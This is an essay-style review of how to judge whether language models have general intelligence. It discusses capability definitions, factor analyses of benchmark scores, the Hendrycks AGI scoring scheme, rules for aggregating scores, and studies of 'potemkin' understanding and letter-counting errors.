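However, *Dynamics and Decomposition* accepts that these parts do not match the steps of the computer program. The arms respond to the speed, but no part calculates how far the valve should move. The dimensions of the arms and linkage, which Watt fixed in advance, make that calculation unnecessary. Because the governor works without one of the expected steps, it is a better example for critics of the argument than the artificial pump, which still does the heart's job.

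Memory, counting and inhibition could be like the steps of that program, which are sensible to list when planning the task but which a successful system need not contain. The governor example isn't enough to establish this for intelligence, though, because keeping a flywheel at a steady speed is a specific capacity. A general capacity might still need separate parts, since one fixed linkage won't suit many different tasks.

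Real brains seem to combine close interaction between regions with some division of labour. *Dynamics and Decomposition* cites a map of the macaque's visual system that has 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all possible ones, yet different regions deal with colour, shape and movement. The same paper describes an artificial network, made up of several smaller ones, that had to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. During training, one of the smaller networks came to handle locations and another identities, although nobody had assigned the tasks.

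### What it takes to have a capability

People who evaluate language models often have to decide what a model can do without knowing how it does it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed when it tried. This definition doesn't require a hierarchy of inner parts. It doesn't require a will either, because a model counts as trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

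They propose a behavioural test of this. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model following an instruction to answer 57 to everything will fail the first check, so it gets no credit for its correct answer. Evaluators can set such answers aside and count how often the model succeeds on the rest.

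Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, an early language model. It scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote questions on which these rules give the wrong answer.

The definition usefully separates competence from performance. A model that adds correctly only when the prompt asks it to write out its working still has the capability, because success in some set of conditions is enough. Success with a calculator does not show that the original model can add, because Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its network and suggest treating a model with complicated software around it as a new model.

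Block's table would pass the behavioural test because its programmers stored 58 as the answer to 24 + 34, and 57 as the answer to every rewording of the original sum. Harding and Sharadin could accept this result. They say that someone who has memorised only the vases in a test cannot really detect forged Ming vases, but someone who has memorised every Ming vase arguably can. Block could accept it too, since his example works only if the table has the capacity to converse. He denied that this capacity amounts to intelligence.

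Harding and Sharadin also recognise that behaviour may not be enough to determine what best explains an output. Understanding a text and tracking which words tend to occur together might produce the same answers in every condition. An evaluator would then have to intervene on the model's internal states to tell them apart. Their definition doesn't specify in advance what the evaluator must find there, and in particular doesn't require the parts a human would use.

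This is a good account of specific capacities, and it undermines the demand that a model do sums the way people do before we say it can do sums. It is harder to apply to general intelligence. We know which changes to an addition question should change the answer, but to test for an ability to succeed across many kinds of task, an evaluator would first have to decide which tasks matter and how many failures to allow. People who disagree about the argument disagree about those two decisions.

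### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that some current AI systems have general intelligence. They used a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their main reason, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, is that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They think we should treat machines in the same way. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

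They also deny that intelligence requires autonomy or a body. Their examples are the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when asked, and an alien known to us only by radio, which we would still call intelligent. Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought these replies dismissed the objections too quickly. Daniel Story pointed out that some of the cognitive tasks humans do involve controlling a body. The commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, so it cannot easily dismiss counting such tasks as human-centred bias.

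Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected on Daily Nous that a large enough lookup table would satisfy the definition without being at all intelligent. This is a good objection to the definition, for the reasons Block gave, but it has little bearing on existing machines, since none of them could be such a table.

Maudlin's other objection also applies to existing machines. When we infer from a person's answers that they are intelligent, we also know that a human brain produced those answers, and perhaps that the person had no phone to consult. He argues that this knowledge is relevant evidence, not a bias. We can usually recognise fruit in a grocer's shop at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so we should be less surprised when one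 produces intelligent-sounding text without thinking.

Maudlin is right that how a system produces its answers matters, but knowing this can also count in a machine's favour. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot hold more than a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. Millière and Buckner add that models have been shown to produce text that was not in their training data. They take more seriously the suspicion that models only interpolate, succeeding on problems similar enough to their training examples and failing on others. Some evidence supports this suspicion, since small changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse.

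Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. They would prove this only if we already knew they were unintelligent, which Chen and his co-authors deny.

The commentary makes a good case that a machine's behaviour can count as evidence even if the machine lacks humanlike parts, but its comparison with people is weaker. We can credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation because people who have some human abilities usually have the others. GPT-5.2's mistakes with short strings suggest that we can't assume this of language models. Tests of a model's behaviour therefore have to cover many more abilities, each separately, before they provide evidence as strong as what we have about people.

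## Language models scored on batteries of ability tests

Researchers have used batteries of tests on language models in two ways. Some compare many models to find out whether abilities correlate across models as they do across people. Others take a list of human abilities and work out how much of it a single model has.

### 591 models and twelve tests

The largest of these comparisons is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). In March 2024, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near copies, so Ilić and Gignac discarded those that looked too similar to others, judging partly by name and size, and kept 591. They chose twelve tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge,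 reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. One test question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and asks which of four endings is most plausible.

All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with typically 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people. Better measurement explains part of the difference, because the tests were long and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people.

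The rest of the human hierarchy fitted less well. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but that statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor and one narrower factor combining knowledge and reading. Some individual correlations are also strange. Knowledge of law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with knowledge of health, while two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same collection correlated at only 0.35, the lowest of all. The language models averaged just over 30 per cent on both sets, and guessing would give about 25, so many of them may not have been doing mathematics.

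### 39 models over seven years

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 well-known models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores on his 14 tests were missing, so his main analysis covered 19 models and five tests: general exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

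Much of that arises because later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests rise together, much as height and vocabulary do in growing children. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance on each test. Krakauer removed this trend by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component then explained 77 per cent of the variance, and the average correlation was 0.71, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. So models that beat the trend on one test tend to beat it on the others.

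Krakauer's evidence for the "fall" in his title is much weaker. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released in the year to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise. But with seven models in each group and five tests, one or two unusual models could produce a drop that large, and he calls his results provisional. He also sees signs of a second factor separating reasoning from recall in models released after September 2024, but he has complete scores for only four of them and no statistical test confirmed it.

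Krakauer argues as well that the general factor hides trade-offs, with strength in one area coming at the expense of another. His evidence is that after he removed the first component, the leftover scores had an average correlation of −0.24. The arithmetic makes a figure like this almost inevitable. All five tests weigh about equally in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. The five leftover scores must then add up to roughly zero, and if *n* quantities with equal variances add up to zero, their average correlation is

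−1 / (n − 1),

which is −0.25 for five tests. The exceptions tell us more. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, which suggests that these pairs have something in common besides general ability.

### Reading a general factor in models

A strong general factor ought to make an isolated failure more surprising. In the earlier example with human tests, someone scored two standard deviations above average on ten tests and two below on the eleventh, so the eleventh score was five standard deviations below the prediction. With 0.81, the average loading Ilić and Gignac found, it would be more than six below. This seems to extend the second step of the argument to machines, since specific abilities correlate even more strongly in models than in people.

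However, neither study tested most of the specific capacities that the argument is about. None of the twelve tests in the larger study measures working memory, processing speed or vision. The results show that a model that scores well in history will probably score well in law, but not whether it can count the brackets in a short string.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The analysis can therefore find a strong general factor even when every model in the sample has the same large gap in its abilities.

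The models are not independent subjects either. Many of those on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few originals, and Krakauer points out that nearly all language models have learned from overlapping internet text. The scores in the larger study also seem to fall into two clumps. On the American history test, for example, the average was 65 per cent and the median 79, with a standard deviation of 31. This is the pattern to expect if some models were close to guessing and most of the others did well. Pooling a weak group with a strong one inflates the correlations between tests, as pooling different species does in studies of primates.

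Size is another possible cause. In the larger study, the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters and slowly after that. A big model trained at great expense may do better on every test, much as a well-funded school gets better results in every subject. That would explain why the scores correlate, but not how a model solves any particular problem.

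Developers also know which tests others will use to judge their models, and may train the models to do well on them. This is one reason Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had argued that a test of intelligence has to be new to whoever takes it, and that models trained on so much human writing may show only "artificial achievement". Ilić and Gignac therefore use the neutral name "artificial general ability".

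Ilić and Gignac discuss a test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ questions for a computer to answer. In the harder version, the computer's makers could not add any data or programs after seeing the questions. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met this standard to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train on the tests. That seems generous, because keeping the exact questions out of the training data does not make the type of question new.

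Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that we can evaluate models without settling what intelligence is. We can measure generality, meaning good performance across a range of tasks, without accepting realism, the assumption that some hidden property called intelligence produces that performance. This fits the argument's own definition of a general capacity. It also means that a general factor, whatever causes it, cannot establish how general a model is, because it shows only which models do better than others, and the best of them might still fail most of the tasks people care about.

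### Ten domains worth ten points each

The most direct way to use the human hierarchy as a standard is to test a model on each ability in it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its more than thirty authors include the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each, so a total score of 100 means AGI.

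| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
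| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, their weakest domain, because they could not retain anything new from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. The closest human case is probably PS, the woman injured at 40, who kept the vocabulary she had but learned few new words. GPT-5 also got none of the four points available for not making up facts.

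The scores are so old that they are little help in judging a mid-2026 model in four of the domains (sound, images, memory and speed). GPT-4 could not process sound or images at all in these tests, and newer models may well do better than GPT-5 in all four. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026.

The two profiles give some evidence about the second step. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the combined score for storage, retrieval and speed stayed at 7 out of 30, while the score for the other seven domains rose from 20 to 50 out of 70. Performance can evidently become much broader while some of the supposedly basic abilities don't improve. Two models are too few for a correlation, but such a large gain would be surprising if general performance depended on those three domains as it seems to in people.

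The total also depends little on the particular capacities in the argument, so a model could fail at everything Sato tested and lose only a few points. Planning is worth one point out of 100, inhibition is not scored separately, and counting appears mostly as part of other tasks. GPT-5 received full marks for arithmetic, although Sato later found that GPT-5.2, a newer version, got 127 × 82 wrong.

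Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test for the abilities themselves because models can work around a missing one. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier work each time it answers. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say the result is an illusion of generality. They also object that rereading requires a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take days or weeks.

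The practical objection is good, but working around a missing ability does not make the performance illusory. P.R. counted aloud because he could not find number words directly, but he still knew how many counters there were. Whether a workaround counts toward general intelligence depends on how well it works across different tasks. Excluding workarounds by definition assumes what the argument was supposed to show, that general intelligence requires these particular abilities.

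The choice of domains and weights is also open to question. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the sixteen abilities on one standard CHC list, all of them physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with no body could therefore score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and no more than 50 on the other CHC-based scale.

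*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that the people who wrote the definition can't revise to suit themselves. But it points out that they still had to decide how to adapt human tests, what to do about memory and how to combine the scores. Even people who accept one list of abilities may argue from another. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then arguing from ten requirements he had set out in a bet instead of the definition he had helped to write.

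### Adding up the scores

The way of combining the scores decides how much a missing ability matters. Adding them, or equivalently taking their average, lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average with a family of means that allow less of this. For scores s_1 to s_n, the mean with exponent *p* is

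M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the mean approaches the lowest score. Three hypothetical systems show the difference.

| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
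|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in all ten | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 in five, 20 in five | 60 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average suits the weaker constitutive reading, on which general intelligence is just breadth and a system that lacks one ability is slightly less general. The minimum and the geometric mean suit the strict constitutive reading, because a single zero makes the result zero. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want both readings. They add up the scores, but also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and warn that a system scoring 90 with no long-term memory storage would be severely impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole ability profile alongside the total.

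On the evidential reading, scores are evidence of a general ability, so each should count according to how well it predicts the others. None of these rules weights scores that way. In a model with a single general factor, a test with loading λ gets a weight proportional to λ/(1 − λ²). Ilić and Gignac's best indicator, a set of questions on algebra and statistics, had a loading of 0.96, and their weakest had 0.64. If we ignore their narrower factor, the best indicator would count about eleven times as much as the weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues count every domain equally.

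The evidential reading depends on the argument's fourth step, that a missing specific capacity should make us doubt what the good scores mean. If a model solves hard equations but cannot add small numbers, we might suspect that it had memorised the equations and give it less credit for them. Even a weighted average does not make this adjustment, because a zero for addition leaves the credit for equations unchanged.

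Fourati combines the results for all exponents from −1 to 1 into one figure, which is 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. This figure puts GPT-5 much further from human intelligence than its average does, but it depends heavily on how one treats zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million and gets a geometric mean of 16. A minimum of one in a hundred would give about 39, and nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between the two minimums.

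The overall score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 gets 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning if one averages the parts of that ability. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the same parts gives 19 per cent, because GPT-5 scored zero on one small part, working out a sorting rule from feedback. With fine enough divisions, almost everyone would score zero on something. Even with only ten domains, a blind historian would score at or near zero for visual processing, and the geometric mean would imply that the historian had little or no general intelligence. The average has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it would put the historian well short of 100 per cent.

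Fourati defends stricter rules by citing the positive manifold, the positive correlations between people's scores on different ability tests, as evidence that abilities depend on each other. But Thomson's model produces the same correlations without any such dependence. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent under stricter rules is closer than its average to the 10 to 18 per cent it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence for the stricter rules, because the percentages measure different things.

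A better way to choose a rule is to ask how many abilities a typical task requires. Suppose that a system is perfect in nine domains and has nothing in the tenth, and that each task needs *k* of the ten, chosen at random. The system will fail whenever the missing one is among them, so its success rate is

1 − k/10.

If each task needs one ability, the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which matches its average score. If each needs three, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and if each needs all ten, it always fails, as the minimum implies. Hendrycks and colleagues say that complex tasks rarely use a single domain, and give the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory. So the minimum is probably much too strict, and the average is probably too lenient unless the system can work around the missing ability.

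None of these rules accounts for how hard the failed tasks were. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. If tasks come in ten levels of difficulty, a system that solves the six easiest levels and one that solves the six hardest both score 60, but only the second resembles a model that does advanced mathematics and miscounts a short string.

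Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster around their average difficulty. This doesn't separate the two systems either, because six neighbouring levels are equally spread out wherever they are on the scale. A system that solved all ten levels would count as less general than both. Their other suggestion, plotting success against difficulty, shows the difference without reducing a model's abilities to one number.

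## Language models that define a concept and fail to apply it

An ability profile records a model's score on each test, but what a good score means depends on who took the test. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o explained a scheme correctly but failed to follow it. The model said that in an ABAB verse, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". Asked separately whether those two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

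Mancoridis and colleagues named such failures after Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. These failures are harder to reconcile with the view that models are intelligent than Sato's arithmetic and bracket errors are, because the model succeeds and fails with the same concept. A mind that understands a rhyme scheme but can't finish a four-line poem is harder to imagine than one that is good at fluid dynamics but bad at brackets.

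### Why a short exam works for people

Nobody can check whether a student would classify every possible poem correctly, so teachers ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

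They state the idea formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts the string as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings for which the following is true:

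if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who interprets every string in the keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation of the concept. A language model has potemkin understanding if it interprets all of those strings correctly but its interpretation, f, still differs from the correct one, f*. Each string it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

In an invented example, people understand "haiku" in one of three ways: as a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct interpretation), as one with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or as any three-line poem. If we ask them whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, only those with the correct interpretation will say no, so this single question is a keystone. A model that accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables will also say no, because the poem has 18, but it will wrongly accept a poem with lines of 6,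 6 and 5.

A keystone is a valid test for language models if every interpretation they might have (the set F_l) is also one that people might have (F_h). Some evidence suggests that this condition doesn't hold. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models gave for abstract grid puzzles. Some rules produced the right answer but weren't the ones the puzzle's designers intended. The models used words about objects much less often in these rules than in the intended ones, but people did not. The models seem to have found shortcuts that people don't take.

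Under the formal definition, however, one wrong answer anywhere in X makes f different from f*, and hardly anyone would pass that test for any concept. When a person who understands haiku miscounts a syllable, we blame a lapse of attention and still say they have the correct interpretation, because we treat f as a description of competence. Experiments on models record performance, so a fair comparison has to allow for similar lapses by models.

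### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They took a correct definition as the keystone. The seven models, from six developers, gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then set each model three kinds of task for the concepts it had defined correctly:

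- **Classifying:** say whether something is an example of the concept.
- **Generating:** write a new example that also meets some extra conditions.
- **Editing:** change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one.

They report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two. The first figure is not the share of wrong answers. Guessing gives 50 per cent on classification, so they doubled the share of wrong answers there to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. (Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 in the conference version, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55.)

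The doubled figure has a sensible meaning, although *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling seems designed to inflate the numbers. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it will get half of its guesses wrong. Its share of wrong answers is then (1 − k)/2, and doubling that gives 1 − k, the share it guessed. The models got about 27 per cent of the classification questions wrong, so on this assumption they guessed on 55 per cent.

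The averages also conceal large differences between subjects. This table gives the plain percentage of wrong answers, without doubling, averaged across the seven models.

| | Classifying (guessing gives 50) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The models were worst at classifying psychological biases but best at writing examples of them. If they simply lacked these concepts, we would expect them to do badly on all three tasks. The material probably explains much of the difference. For classification, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and their answers were checked against the majority view of three psychologists. It is often debatable whether an upset stranger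 is catastrophising. Writing an obvious case is easier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in generating examples of biases.

Game theory shows the opposite pattern, and here the extra conditions probably matter. In one generating task, a model had to invent a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither can do better by changing their own probabilities. The task also specified how often one player should take the first action. Suppose that this probability is 0.3. The other player's two actions must then be equally good on average, or that player would not be willing to randomise. If the first of those actions pays *a* or *b*, depending on what the opponent does, and the second pays *c* or *d*, the numbers have to satisfy

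0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3c + 0.7d.

The payoffs 8, 2, 1 and 5 work, since both sides come to 3.8. A student could understand the equilibrium and still fail to find such numbers without paper. A wrong answer might come from an arithmetic error, a failure to meet another condition or a misunderstanding of the concept. Individual rates also depend on very few answers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all nine generating tasks in game theory.

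### Would people do any better?

The LessWrong post's more serious criticism is that students often memorise definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They printed examples of errors that people who understand the concept would not make, but they chose those examples for that reason. The critic would have liked a human comparison but doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

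This criticism undermines the formal argument as well as the experiment. If some people can define a concept but not apply it, a correct definition is not a keystone. The models' failures are then not potemkins by the formal definition, because the models have not passed a test that would establish understanding in a person. The models would still have failed to apply the concepts, but people could fail in the same way.

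Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address a similar worry with a simulation in which a model had to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, to pass an initial test. They then checked whether it would get ten further examples right, and found that lengthening the initial test improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that is right 73 per cent of the time will reach it about 4 per cent of the time (0.73^10), and even someone who is right 95 per cent of the time will miss it about 40 per cent of the time. The models in the simulation may have had a partial grasp of many concepts, which a pass mark of ten out of ten would hide.

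The study shows that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it would apply the concept reliably. That conclusion doesn't depend on how well people would have done. Showing that the models' understanding was an illusion would require separating failures due to a missing concept from failures due to a difficult task, and the published rates combine the two.

### Models that reject their own examples

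A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of a haiku would write incorrect haiku and then classify them as correct. Mancoridis and colleagues tested nine models for this kind of consistency. They asked each model for examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, contradicted itself less than 2 per cent of the time.

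Such disagreements are a problem for the formal framework, which gives every model a single interpretation f. GPT-4o seems to have had at least two ideas of what rhymes, one for writing poems and one for answering questions about them. Yetman's account of representation suggests how this could happen, since it allows the same internal representation to produce reliable success or failure, depending on the procedure that uses it. A good map of Toronto, for example, will reliably mislead someone who lines up its compass rose the wrong way round. GPT-4o may likewise have represented which words rhyme without using that information when it chose "soft". If so, it had the knowledge but did not connect it to the task.

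Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes five related questions, answers them, and then grades its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. To catch models that approve of everything, the researchers also had each model write subtly wrong answers and grade them. On average, the grades differed from what they should have been 31 per cent of the time, which becomes 0.62 after doubling.

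They call this figure a lower bound on misunderstanding because it doesn't count cases where the grader wrongly approves a bad answer. That holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding. The grader had instructions to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was completely correct, so it might reject a right answer for a careless step. A model might also try to write a wrong answer and accidentally write a right one.

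The two tests of consistency also give conflicting results. Of the nine models, o3-mini disagreed least with its own examples and GPT-4o disagreed most, yet o3-mini had the higher rate on the automatic test. Across all nine, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but if both tests measured how incoherent a model's concepts are, the correlation should be clearly positive.

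### What newer models still get wrong

The seven models in the main experiment came out in 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on 2026 models. Only one of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, reasons in writing before it answers, as most leading models now do. It got 9 per cent of the game theory classifications wrong, compared with 24 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. Written reasoning seems to have helped with game theory because there was something definite to work out, but R1 did worse than V3 on psychological biases and on editing.

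*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion with results from tests of whether models can work out what other people know and believe. On most of these tests, reasoning models did significantly better than most other models. The difference was greatest on a test that penalises inconsistency heavily, because it gives credit only for getting every question of a type right. GPT-4o's self-contradictions may well be rarer in its successors.

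The closest thing to a new test of definitions is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which tested whether models detect falsified definitions. Its results are less encouraging. In 78 cases, the reasoning versions of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 accepted a false definition that at least one model without written reasoning had rejected. One of these definitions was of standby redundancy, in which a spare part takes over when the primary part fails. The falsified version left out the words about the primary part, but the reasoning models filled in the missing information and accepted the definition. With "demand paging", a way of managing computer memory, a model identified the problem in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

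In these cases, models recognise a definition rather than apply one, and we can't learn how often reasoning helps by counting cases selected for this pattern. People also make this kind of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built it. They correct the question without noticing, and we don't conclude that they have never understood the story.

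### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Language models became notorious for failing to say how many r's are in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that this failure may have little to do with counting. A model receives tokens instead of letters, and "strawberry" may arrive as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". To answer correctly, the model must have learned that the first contains one r, the second none and the third two. Grzankowski and colleagues think the limitation is closer to perceptual than cognitive. Similarly, someone with excellent hearing can't count the vibrations in a musical note, because they hear a pitch instead of separate vibrations.

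The comparison has limits, because a model that can spell the word out when asked has the information it needs. A person who can't read a distant sign moves closer, and a model that doesn't spell the word first has made a mistake, though not in counting. Tokens may also group several digits or brackets together, which could explain some of the errors Sato found. But a model that reasons in writing can list the characters one at a time, and GPT-5.2 often got the brackets wrong even when it reasoned, so tokens are probably not the whole explanation for the bracket errors.

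An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure, such as reading individual letters in a test of counting or doing arithmetic in the game theory task. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines are fair only if both face similar constraints. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have since applied the point to language models. Grzankowski and colleagues report that Millière and Rathkopf list auxiliary demands, limits on computation and interference between a model's internal mechanisms as reasons why a competent model might perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf consider it an anthropocentric bias to overlook such obstacles because people don't face them. They describe a second form of the bias, dismissing a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently.

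Without some discipline, this could excuse any failure at all. An auxiliary demand is a claim about what caused an error, and evaluators can test it:

- They can remove the demand. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" but counts correctly when spaces separate them, the tokens were to blame. If it still miscounts, they were not.
- They can keep the demand and remove the concept. A model that often forgets to include the word "gravity" in an ordinary sentence will also forget it in a sentence that has to contain a paradox.
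- They can put people under the same constraint, for instance by having students invent the game with the mixed equilibrium in their heads.
- They can allow more computation and see whether the errors disappear.

*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, provides a good example of the last control. On its hard problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.5 per cent at medium reasoning effort, 65 at high effort and 69 at the highest setting, so its medium-effort score greatly understated what it could do. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored between 49 and 51 per cent at all three settings, so a lack of reasoning effort doesn't explain its errors. More computation removed only some of Sol's difficulty, since even at the highest setting its accuracy fell from 94.5 per cent on easy problems to 69 on hard ones.

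A control for the rhyming poem would be to ask GPT-4o to list words that rhyme with "out" and then choose one. If it still wrote "soft", its problem would be following the rhyme scheme. If it chose a word from the list, we would say it had the concept but needed prompting to use it.

### Strange intelligence

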